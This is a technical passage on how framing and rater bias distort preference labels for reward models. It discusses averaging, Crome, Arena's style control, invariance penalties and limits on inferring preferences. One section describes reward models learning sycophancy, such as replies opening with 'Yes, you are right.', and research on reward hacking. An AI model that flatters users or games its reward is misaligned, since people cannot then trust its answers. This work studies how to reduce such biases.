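Here $c$ is 0.40 and $q$ is 0.75, which gives A 60%. The frame-followers favour neither answer overall, but they still count in the total, so they reduce A's margin over one half from 25 points to 10. The reward gap is 0.41, compared with 1.10 under discarding.

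The margin shrinks by the same amount as if someone had randomly flipped 30% of consistent raters' labels. Averaging the versions equally therefore turns a bias toward one answer into random error. With 100 labels under each version, the standard error of the gap is about 0.11, so A's lead is clear.

Goldin and Reck describe the same effect in a referendum where support depends on how officials word the question. If half the voters see each wording, the average share in favor is closer to one half than the share among consistent voters. The same side still has the majority, but the outcome can change if the measure needs a supermajority. With the numbers from the tag example, 75% of consistent voters support the measure, which is enough to pass a two-thirds threshold, but the measure fails because average support is only 60%.

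Goldin and Reck suggest that the consistent voters' choices may be the best guide in such a case, but relying on them here would leave out most of the voters. Averaging doesn't recover the frame-followers' preferences either, since the average is 60% whatever those voters prefer.

Designers also use thresholds in reward-model training, for example by keeping only comparisons on which at least 70% of raters agree. Even without a threshold, the pull towards one half distorts trade-offs between items. Suppose 75% of consistent raters prefer the accurate answer in one pair and 75% prefer the tactful answer in another. If every rater is consistent about accuracy but only 40% are consistent about tact, the reward gap is 1.10 for accuracy and 0.41 for tact. The language model will then give up tact for accuracy more readily, though the consistent raters favoured both by the same margin.

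The estimated gap also shrinks when every rater has a real preference. Suppose the true gap between two answers is 2 for everyone, and screen position adds 2 in one layout and subtracts 2 in the other. Raters choose the better answer 98% of the time in the first layout and 50% of the time in the second. The average is 74%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.05, about half the true value.

### The mix of frames can change the winner

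If a share $w$ of the labels comes from the tagged version, A's average support is $0.30 + 0.60w$. The designer sets $w$:

| Versions shown | Choose A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Untagged only | 30% | −0.85 |
| Three untagged for each tagged | 45% | −0.20 |
| Equal numbers | 60% | 0.41 |
| Three tagged for each untagged | 75% | 1.10 |
| Tagged only | 90% | 2.20 |

B wins if fewer than a third of the labels come from the tagged version. A designer could accidentally skew the result by testing three wordings of the tag ("expert-written", "written by a specialist", "checked by an expert") against one plain version and giving all four versions equal weight. If each wording has the same effect, A gets 75%. This matches the share of consistent raters who prefer A only because the tag appears in 75% of the versions.

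Equal numbers of tagged and untagged labels are also not fully balanced, because the tag appears only on A. Suppose the designer adds a version with the tag on B, and 10% of raters choose A there. Averaging the two tagged versions gives 50%, a tie, but averaging all three gives 43%, which puts B ahead.

Averaging approval over the order in which two answers appear on screen is much easier to defend than averaging over the wording of a question. Two answers can appear in only two orders, and each is the mirror image of the other, so there is a good reason to show both equally often. But nobody can list all the ways to word a question, and there is no obvious rule for how much each wording should count.

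When rewording raises some ratings and lowers others, as with the PluriHarms prompts about security flaws, the choice of wording hardly affects the average. The mix of wordings matters much more for the reactor prompts, whose averages were about 15 points apart.

The small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues suggests that wording can have large effects on a group's average, since its two pairs of prompts differed by 17.7 points on average. This is hard to reconcile with their report that only about 13% of the 15 participants moved by 15 points or more, because nearly everyone else would have had to move in the same direction by just under 15 points.

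### When the average is the right target

Averaging is better justified if the frames bring different legitimate considerations to mind. Economists describe such variation in choices with random utility models, in which the value a person puts on an option changes between occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues also cite the political scientist John Zaller, who argued in 1992 that people hold many considerations on most political topics, some of them conflicting, rather than a single attitude, and that they answer from whichever considerations are prominent at the time.

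Suppose answer A is thorough and answer B is quick to use. The word "helpful" may make a rater think of thoroughness, while "assist the user effectively" may suggest speed. Thoroughness and speed are both reasons to prefer an answer, and the wording, which isn't a reason, draws attention to one or the other. If the rater chooses A under three of four such wordings, Ghafouri and colleagues would accept that as a weak preference for A, and they consider training on the 75% figure defensible.

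This view also suggests how often to use each frame, though Ghafouri and colleagues don't say so. If thoroughness matters to users in three out of four situations, the designer can choose wordings that bring it to mind about three-quarters of the time. The expert tag has no such justification, because it gives raters no information about the answers. Using three tagged versions for each untagged one also gives A 75% and a gap of 1.10, so the reward model learns the same thing from the tag as from a real weak preference.

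Ghafouri and colleagues name two exceptions to the random-utility view. One is this kind of variation, which follows wording or presentation order and which the model should not learn. The other is the rater with no preference. That rater's choices may average 50%, which the reward model will treat as evidence that the answers are equally good.

That may be harmless for two greetings, but it is more serious if B contains an error that only 20% of raters can detect. If those raters all choose A and the other 80% split evenly, A gets 60% and a gap of 0.41, the same as in the tag example. A random-utility model would represent this as a mild preference for A, even though every rater who could detect the error chose A.

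The average alone can't distinguish these cases. Reporting the results for each version separately helps detect the tag's effect, because a change from 30% to 90% clearly indicates that the framing affects approval. It doesn't help detect the undetected error, since approval could be 60% under every wording.

### Biases that every version shares

Averaging can only balance influences that differ between the versions. Goldin and Reck give an example in which people choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, with a randomly assigned default. Some people accept whatever the default is, and the others choose actively but put too much weight on having money immediately. Averaging over the two defaults keeps the default from favouring either payment, but the impatience still affects the result because the smaller payment is immediate in both versions. To measure the impatience,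 researchers would also need choices in which both payments come later.

The same problem could arise from raters' working conditions, though this is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the score $r$ that a rater gives an answer depend on the rater's state $s$, such as being rested or under strain. The share choosing A over the whole dataset is then an average over states:

$$\bar p = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma\big(r(A \mid s) - r(B \mid s)\big)\big]$$

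If raters' states vary independently and their effects centre on a stable preference, they act like extra label noise, and their influence on the average shrinks as the dataset grows. But if one state is persistently common and pushes choices in a consistent direction, the average stays shifted however large the dataset is, even when each rater's state is independent of everyone else's. If states are also correlated, for instance because raters share a difficult workload, each extra label adds less information, so the average is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent labels.

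Suppose raters under strain choose an emotionally validating answer 70% of the time, rested raters choose it 50% of the time, and 30% of labels come from raters under strain. The validating answer is then chosen 56% of the time overall, a log-odds gap of 0.24. Ten wordings of the question would give the same 56% if the same workforce answered them all. To detect the effect of strain, the designer would have to vary the working conditions and record them.

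### Varying irrelevant features inside the training data

A reward model can itself be sensitive to framing, however the designer handles the raters' labels. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies (a word or fragment of a word) as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. The scores differed more among positive words than among negative ones, and a negative version of the question reversed this pattern. This shows that the phrasing of a question affects how finely a reward model distinguishes between the same words, though it isn't a clean failure of the frame half of the test, because the two questions ask for different things.

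In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this kind of sensitivity by adding artificial pairs to the training data. Their method, Crome, assumes that an answer's true reward depends only on the question and a few causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance. Other features, such as length and formatting, are spurious, meaning they may correlate with approval in the data but don't make an answer better.

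Crome starts by having a language model name the causal attributes. The language model then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute, while changing as little else as possible. For example, if it adds a factual error to an answer, the original and the altered version form a training pair with the original marked as better. These pairs, which Srivastava and colleagues call causal augmentations, train the reward model to respond to reasons.

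Neutral augmentations train it on the frame half. In the main version of Crome, these take two answers to one question and attach them to an unrelated question. Two answers about photosynthesis are equally useless to someone asking about tax, so the pair gets a tie label. If the reward model still prefers the longer answer, training reduces that preference. The loss for a tie with score difference $\Delta$ is

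$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln\sigma(\Delta) + \ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is lowest when $\Delta$ is zero. This is also the loss for a comparison whose average approval is 50%. Crome therefore assigns by rule the result that equal averaging would reach if every rater were a frame-follower.

Crome keeps only the artificial pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong, then trains on them together with the original preference data.

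Srivastava and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose preference labels come from GPT-4. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, and reWordBench repeats such tests after changes that should preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. (Its creators had not released reWordBench, so the researchers rebuilt it with their help.) These are the accuracies for Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B:

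| Training method | UltraFeedback, unseen pairs | RewardBench | Chat-Hard part of RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.60% | 79.14% | 58.85% | 61.48% |
| RRM | 74.75% | 83.46% | 69.15% | 65.69% |
| Crome | 74.00% | 85.46% | 65.83% | 69.81% |

Crome did best on the reworded tests and worst, by a small margin, on new pairs from UltraFeedback, its training source. A designer should expect this if ordinary training had picked up some habits peculiar to UltraFeedback, since those habits help on more data of the same kind. Crome's weaker result on Chat-Hard, a set of difficult chat comparisons, is less welcome. It also fell behind RRM there with Qwen2.5-7B, though it did better than RRM with the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

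For the Bradley-Terry models built on Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on RewardBench's safety comparisons rose from 69.30% with ordinary training to 84.05% with Crome. These results show no sign of damage from tie labels on irrelevant answers, even though a dangerous answer is worse than a harmless one when neither addresses the question.

The researchers also tried neutral pairs closer to the framing pairs a designer would show to people. In one variant, a language model paraphrased an answer, and the two versions got a tie label. In another, it rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping other features of its style. All the neutral variants did better than causal augmentations alone. Unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, and matching the content worked best on reWordBench. Paraphrasing an answer, like rewording a question for raters, may accidentally change the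 substance.

Averaging requires a list of frames, while Crome requires a list of reasons, which should be much shorter because an answer can have countless irrelevant features. Srivastava and colleagues prove, for a simplified case with perfect rewrites, that the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of causal attributes and grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious ones. Real rewrites are imperfect, and Crome calls a language model several times for each original pair.

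The language model that names the attributes and writes the new answers considerably affects the outcome. In the main experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the altered answers. When the open model Gemma-3-27B did both jobs, Crome still beat the other methods overall. But for reward models that compare two answers directly, its gain on reWordBench over ordinary training fell from 12.7 points to 7.9. If the language model's list omits something that raters care about, such as tact, no causal pair will teach the reward model to value it, and the neutral pairs may teach the reward model to ignore it.

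Crome also keeps the original labels, which limits how well it can correct for a frame in the interface. In the tag example, the training data still includes the texts of A and B with 90% approval for A, but not the tag. Rewriting A to contain an error adds a pair in which A is preferred to the damaged version, but this doesn't show whether B is better than A.

If the tag tended to appear on answers with a recognisable style, the neutral pairs could help indirectly by discouraging the reward model from rewarding that style. But if tagged answers tended to sound authoritative, and the language model counted authority as a causal attribute, the new pairs would strengthen the bias. To find out what raters think of A without the tag, the designer needs labels from people who saw A untagged.

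## Modelling the rater's bias to recover the underlying preference

A designer who already has a large set of labels tagged by frame can try to model how strongly each frame pushes raters, subtract that effect, and treat what is left as the latent preference. This uses every label, as averaging does, but it aims to recover what raters would choose if no frame influenced them. The result depends on the model of the frames' effects, and the labels can confirm only part of that model.

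### A frame term and its zero point

The simplest version adds one term to the Bradley-Terry formula. If $g$ is the reward gap and $b_d$ is the push towards A under display $d$, then

$$\text{log-odds of choosing A} = g + b_d$$

The designer fits the scores and the pushes together, then drops the pushes and trains the language model on the scores alone.

In the tag example, $g + b_d$ is −0.85 without the tag and 2.20 with it. The two pushes must therefore differ by 3.04, but two equations can't fix three unknowns. Raising $g$ by any amount and lowering both pushes by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. The designer has to decide where the push is zero:

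| Assumption | Push without the tag | Push with the tag | Latent gap | Share who would choose A with no push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The untagged display is neutral | 0 | 3.04 | −0.85 | 30% |
| The displays push equally in opposite directions | −1.52 | 1.52 | 0.67 | 66% |
| The tagged display is neutral | −3.04 | 0 | 2.20 | 90% |

All three rows fit the data perfectly. A comes out ahead if the neutral point is more than 28% of the way from the untagged display to the tagged one. With 100 labels under each display, the standard error of the gap is about 0.2 in each of the first two rows. With 10,000 labels under each, it falls to about 0.02, but the designer still can't tell which row is right. The table covers the same range as Goldin and Reck's bounds, 30% to 90%.

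Some frames have a natural zero point. If the frame is screen position, A appears on the left in one layout and on the right in the other. A pull towards the left should be equally strong whichever answer is there, so the midpoint between the two layouts is a sensible zero. For the tag, the untagged display is the more natural zero because it marks neither answer.

The formula also assumes that the tag pushes every rater by the same amount. The earlier division into consistent raters and frame-followers gives the same two percentages without that assumption. The designer can compare the two accounts by moving the tag to B. The formula then predicts log-odds of −0.85 − 3.04 = −3.89, so only 2% of raters would choose A. If the raters who chose A under both displays really do ignore the tag, 30% would still choose A.

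Suppose the true figure is 10%, as in the earlier example of averaging three displays. Then neither account fits, because the tag pushes by 3.04 towards A but only 1.35 towards B. The zero point is also still unsettled, because the midpoint between the two tagged displays is a tie, while the untagged display puts B ahead by 0.85.

### Style control in a public ranking of chatbots

On the site now called Arena (previously Chatbot Arena and then LMArena), users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. A Bradley-Terry regression turns the votes into a score for each chatbot. If users like long, heavily formatted answers, chatbots that write them will score higher. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which adds frame terms for four features: length, headers, bold text and lists. (LMSYS was the group then running the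 site.)

For each feature, the regression divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, then normalises the result. Before normalisation, a 20-token gap in length gives a value of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Two answers with the same length and formatting get a value of zero.

LMSYS reports these coefficients:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
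|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after normalisation, a one-unit advantage in length raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The coefficient for lists more than triples when the regression leaves out length, presumably because answers with many lists also tend to be long. The term for a framing feature picks up the effect of anything correlated with that feature, including real merit.

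The correction moved some chatbots a long way in the overall ranking:

| Chatbot | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The top chatbot, a version of ChatGPT, stayed first. Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts, though LMSYS writes that it rose substantially. Claude 3 Opus gained two places from the length correction and eight from the formatting correction, so its rank depends heavily on which features LMSYS treats as style. LMSYS acknowledges that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

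Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji counts and five levels of sentiment, though Arena warns that positive sentiment may go along with better answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) similarly controls for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time is a much clearer example of framing than length, since a delay doesn't change the answer's text.

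Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two terms that the site added in May 2026 for effects it found after it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. In the resulting votes, there was a bias towards the chatbot on the left and an advantage for chatbots made by the same organisation as the one the user had been talking to. Correcting for position is easy to defend. The same-organisation advantage is harder to classify, because a chatbot from the same developer might continue the conversation more coherently, which would be a reason to prefer it.

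In August 2025, Arena made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default for chatbots that search the web, after noticing that style affected those votes differently. So the style correction that seemed reasonable for ordinary chat did not carry over to search.

### Why a reward model needs more than a frame term

A designer can't always use this regression to train a reward model. Arena's ranking gives each chatbot a single score, regardless of the length of any particular answer. Votes on long and short answers by the same chatbot can therefore help separate the effect of length from the chatbot's score. A reward model instead scores the text itself, so its score can include a bonus for length, which leaves nothing for the frame term to explain.

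The tag avoids this problem because it isn't part of the reward model's input. The same two texts appear with and without the tag, so their scores can't explain any difference in the ratings. If the bias comes from a feature of the text instead, the designer needs some way to keep the score from depending on that feature.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, do this with a penalty. They start from a causal diagram with four variables: a spurious feature $Z$ such as length, the text $T$ of the question and answer, the true reward $R$, and the label $L$. Raters' labels depend on the true reward, but an arrow also runs directly from $Z$ to $L$ to represent bias, such as choosing an answer because it is long.

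The diagram divides the text into a part that $Z$ doesn't affect, a part that has no direct effect on the label, and a remainder connected with both. A reward model free of the bias would use only the part that $Z$ doesn't affect. Its score would then be the same for the answer as written and for the answer as it would have been with a different $Z$:

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

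Wang and colleagues call this counterfactual invariance. Training on it directly requires versions of the same answer at several lengths, which they consider very hard to produce. Crome has a language model write altered answers, but Wang and colleagues use a condition they can check with existing answers. If the score depends only on the part of the text that $Z$ doesn't affect, in their diagram it must be statistically independent of $Z$, so short and long answers should have the same distribution of scores.

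To enforce this, they sort answers into bins by $Z$ and add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

$P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two bins is the largest difference between their averages for any function of the score in a chosen family. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. An unconditional version compares all the answers in each bin, while a conditional version compares chosen answers only with chosen answers and rejected answers only with rejected answers.

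Independence from length is a weaker condition than invariance to it. Suppose a reward model adds a point for padding in essays and subtracts one for padding in maths. The two effects can cancel across the dataset, so short and long answers have the same distribution of scores even though padding changes the score of every answer.

The penalty also doesn't correct for the expert tag when raters are assigned to see it at random. Each text appears equally often with and without the tag, so the scores in the two bins already match, and the reward model would still learn the average gap of 0.41. The frame term suits influences that appear only on the rater's screen, while the penalty is better for features that the reward model can detect in the text.

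### What the penalty achieved

Wang and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3 8B, an open language model, with four kinds of bias. For sycophancy, they wrote prompts in which the user suggests an answer but claims to be unsure. They put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen reply 80% of the time and at the start of the rejected reply 20% of the time. After training, they sampled 50 replies to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase:

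| Reward model | Prompts for which every reply contained the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The penalty clearly weakened the habit, but by this measure a model that used the phrase in 49 of 50 replies would count as free of it. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a stock phrase, but not whether the model would correct a user who was wrong, because the user's suggestion in the prompt template was correct.

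Another test used reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon. The researchers selected the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular topic, such as food, and then trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative. On Yelp, the conditional penalty reduced the average size of the bias from 13.9 to 0.6 and raised accuracy from about 70% to 98%. The IMDB results, averaged over three topics, were less favourable to it:

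| Reward model | Accuracy without the topic | Accuracy with the topic | Average size of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 73.9% | 18.2 |
| Unconditional penalty | 87.9% | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| Conditional penalty | 60.6% | 57.6% | 6.2 |

The conditional penalty removed the most bias but also much of the model's ability to classify reviews. A classifier that guesses at random also lacks this bias, so a designer who looked only at the bias measure would pick the worst model. On the Amazon reviews, however, the conditional version was the most accurate, and the unconditional version was slightly less accurate than ordinary training on most measures. Choosing between the versions therefore requires checking their accuracy against trusted answers, which exist for the sentiment of a review but often not for a preference between two replies.

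The labels in the review test were all correct, and the bias came from how the researchers selected the reviews. The test is therefore about misleading correlations in general, and only indirectly about biased raters.

For length bias, the researchers compared their method with an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. Across many training runs, their method produced higher win rates against the starting model, and stronger penalties moved shorter answers up the ranking. For demographic bias, the average effect of gender, race and age on decisions fell from 0.121 with ordinary training to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. But the conditional version raised the effect of gender in the implicit test from 0.181 to 0.264, and both versions raised the effect of age in the explicit test from 0.007 to 0.018.

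### When length is sometimes a reason

These corrections assume that the named feature never makes an answer better, which isn't always true of length. An extra paragraph may be padding, but LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better.

Suppose that on maths questions, longer answers deserve a reward gap of 1 because they show their working, and raters have no bias towards length. In small talk, longer answers deserve nothing extra, but raters favour them by 1 anyway. The labels then show the same effect of length on both kinds of question:

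| Treatment | Gap for longer answers in maths (should be 1) | Gap for longer answers in small talk (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the effect of length in | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the effect of length | 0 | 0 |

Fitting a separate length term for each kind of question doesn't help, because both terms come out at 1. The designer has to know beforehand which one represents bias.

The independence penalty has the same problem. If long answers deserve an average score of 2 and short ones an average of 1, a strong enough penalty gives both groups the same average and removes the deserved difference. This happens when something outside Wang and colleagues' causal diagram, such as the care that went into an answer, increases both its length and its quality. They explain in a footnote that the "true" causal relationship means what the user believes to be true, so the method takes the user's judgement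 as given.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) gives good reason to want some correction for rater bias. It found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This supports giving factual errors more weight, but it doesn't show that length should be ignored, since an answer can be too short to be useful.

An experiment can separate some of these cases. The designer could add empty sentences to a random half of the answers. In the example above, the padding would increase approval in small talk but not in maths, so the designer could remove the length effect only in small talk. LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and formatting because its analysis used ordinary votes and could not rule out hidden links between style and quality. Such a trial works only if the designer can recognise an empty sentence, which is hard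 in small talk because a few extra friendly words may be part of what a user wants.

### Why choices alone cannot identify a preference

More experiments narrow down how raters behave under different frames, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour isn't enough to determine what that person wants.

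A person can be described by a reward function $R$, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the person's rationality and biases. The resulting behaviour is a policy $\pi$, which specifies an action for every situation, so $p(R) = \pi$. An observer who knows $\pi$ has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

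For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to $\pi$, since one planner outputs $\pi$ for every reward function. An observer therefore cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour without assuming something about the planner.

Someone might hope that a preference for simple explanations would exclude such contrived planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then construct three degenerate pairs, which explain the behaviour perfectly and are about as simple as any explanation can be. Here is what each pair implies about a rater who chooses A with the tag and B without it:

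| Planner and reward | What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Nothing | By a fixed rule that ignores what the rater wants |
| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | To choose A when it has the tag and B when it doesn't | Always takes the most valued option |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | To avoid making exactly those choices | Always takes the least valued option |

The reward function $R_\pi$ gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and $-p_g$ takes the one with the lowest.

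These pairs are simple because any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce $\pi$, and a degenerate pair adds only a few lines of code. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation is longer because it must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. They offer this claim as a conjecture, and support it by pointing to how much detail an account of human biases needs and to the failure of past attempts to find a simple one.

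Even an observer who could exclude the degenerate pairs couldn't tell a preference from its opposite from behaviour alone. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite. If $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, and the second pair takes only two more minus signs to describe. In the tag example, raters might prefer B by 0.85, usually choose what they prefer, and feel a push of 3.04 from the tag. Or they might prefer A by 0.85, usually choose what they like less, and feel the same push. Both explanations give log-odds of −0.85 and 2.20.

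The result depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. The sensible explanation could be the shortest program in a language designed to make it so. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short, but nobody has precisely defined "reasonable". The simplicity argument still fails if we count running time as well as program length, because the degenerate pairs run nearly as fast as the behaviour they reproduce.

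Guessing wrong can lead to high regret, which is the difference between the most value a system could have achieved and the value it does achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem that, for any policy, some reward function gives the system at least half the greatest possible regret. If every reward function remains possible, the system can't rule out regret that large.

Two of the degenerate pairs are reasonable descriptions of some raters, though no designer would conclude that raters always choose what they like least. A rater who has a non-attitude and follows the frame fits the pair with zero reward. A rater who really does value expert authorship comes close to the pair with reward $R_\pi$. The data also don't determine whether the gap is −0.85 or 0.67, and both values come from ordinary assumptions.

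### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for the missing beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. These beliefs can't be learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions.

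In the tag example, a designer needs to assume that raters value the answers and not the tag, that they tend to choose what they value, and that some particular display is neutral. These assumptions rule out the degenerate and reversed explanations and leave only one possible gap. Few people would object to the first two for most raters, but which answer wins depends on which display the designer treats as neutral.

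The designer can test that assumption by showing raters two identical answers and tagging one. The true gap is then zero, so any preference for the tagged copy measures the push. If about 95% choose the tagged copy, the log-odds are close to 3, which matches the difference between the two displays of A and B. That match supports treating the untagged display as neutral, with a gap of −0.85.

If only 82% choose the tagged copy, the push is about 1.5. This matches the tagged display's push in the table row with equal and opposite pushes, but it doesn't confirm that row. Without the tag, identical answers have no push by symmetry, whereas that row has a push of 1.5 against A. If that row were right, the natural conclusion would be that the tag affects the choice between A and B more than the choice between identical answers, which contradicts the model's assumption of a constant push. Raters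 comparing identical texts also have only the tag to go on, so their choices may overstate its effect elsewhere.

A designer can also measure the bias on questions with known answers, by attaching the tag to wrong answers in arithmetic and seeing how often raters follow it. The designer can then use the result to correct labels on contested questions. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an approach of this kind, which learns the planner from cases where the reward is known, and another that starts from noisy rationality and lets the planner adapt to the behaviour. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, cite a 2019 attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

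Information about how someone reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and believe, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, from his behaviour, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

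If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimates its chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. The observer would still have to assume that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability. With human raters, a designer can record cruder evidence, such as whether a rater scrolled through both answers before choosing, since a rater who never opened B can't have preferred A for its accuracy.

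Asking people which of their own choices were biased is less reliable than it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which judgements of rationality differed between cultures and between people in the same culture. In one, the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. Framing could therefore distort the answers a designer would use to identify its effect on other answers.

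### When the model of the bias is wrong

Any model of raters will be wrong to some degree. Hong and colleagues examined how much that matters for demonstrations, where a program infers a person's goal from their actions. They measured error in the assumed model by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Their negative result concerns tasks with a continuous range of actions. However small the permitted error in the model, and whatever actions the program has observed, a person could behave within that error everywhere and still have a true goal so far from the inferred one that the squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible value.

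In the paper's example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the program has observed one action. The real person behaves as the program assumes, except that if their goal has a particular extreme value, they are a billion times more likely to choose an action within a tiny interval around the observed one. The interval can be so narrow that the person would almost never choose an action in it, which keeps the overall error small. But the observed action is overwhelming evidence for the extreme goal, and the program does not account for this.

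When a rater chooses between two answers, there is no continuous range where such a spike could go unnoticed. But small errors in estimating the share of raters who prefer an answer can still matter when nearly everyone agrees. Mistaking 50% for 51% changes the reward gap by 0.04. Mistaking 99% for 99.9% is a slightly smaller error, but it changes the gap by 2.31, from 4.60 to 6.91.

Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result. If both the real and the assumed behaviour are strongly log-concave in the reward's parameters $\theta$, then

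$$E\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\, E\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\theta^*$ is the true one, $\pi^*$ is the person's behaviour, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model, and $c$ measures the curvature of the likelihood. The squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a better model gives a tighter limit on the reward error. Roughly, log-concavity means that once raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive. Hong and colleagues consider this natural for many biases, but they give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

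For preference labels, the bound is weakest on lopsided comparisons. With a single parameter equal to the reward gap, the Bradley-Terry curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of choosing A. The curvature is 0.25 for a tie and 0.045 for a gap of 3, so the factor $2/c$ rises from 8 to about 44. With several parameters, one comparison can't satisfy the condition because it contains no information about some combinations of them. A whole dataset might satisfy it if the scores are a weighted sum of features. A large neural network's scores don't have this form, so the theorem gives no direct guarantee for such a network.

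Hong and colleagues found that errors in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model of the person improved. They tested this on simulated people who were shortsighted or underestimated chance, and on data from ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. A program had to infer the pad's location. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed near-perfect piloting would get the location wrong. The inferred location became more accurate as the assumed model grew closer to the players, with no sign of the sudden failures in the negative result.

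Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a program given an exact model of a simulated person's irrationality could often infer more about that person's goals than it could from a perfectly rational person. In small random decision problems, this was true of almost every type of irrationality they tried, at one or more strengths.

One of their examples involves a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges in much the same way whatever speed they prefer. A shortsighted driver who wants to go fast swerves off the road to overtake, so the manoeuvre reveals the preference. The program had to identify which of four goals the driver had:

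| How many steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With seven steps of planning, the program learned almost nothing, since guessing among four goals also gives 25%.

A known bias can make ratings more informative. If 99% of raters choose A over B, the reward gap is 4.60, but 100 labels estimate it with a standard error of about 1 because only about one of them favours B. Suppose the designer adds a tag to B that is known to raise its apparent reward by exactly 3. Now 83% choose A, and the standard error falls to 0.27. The designer then adds 3 to the measured gap to recover the original one, with much more precision than the unbiased labels would give.

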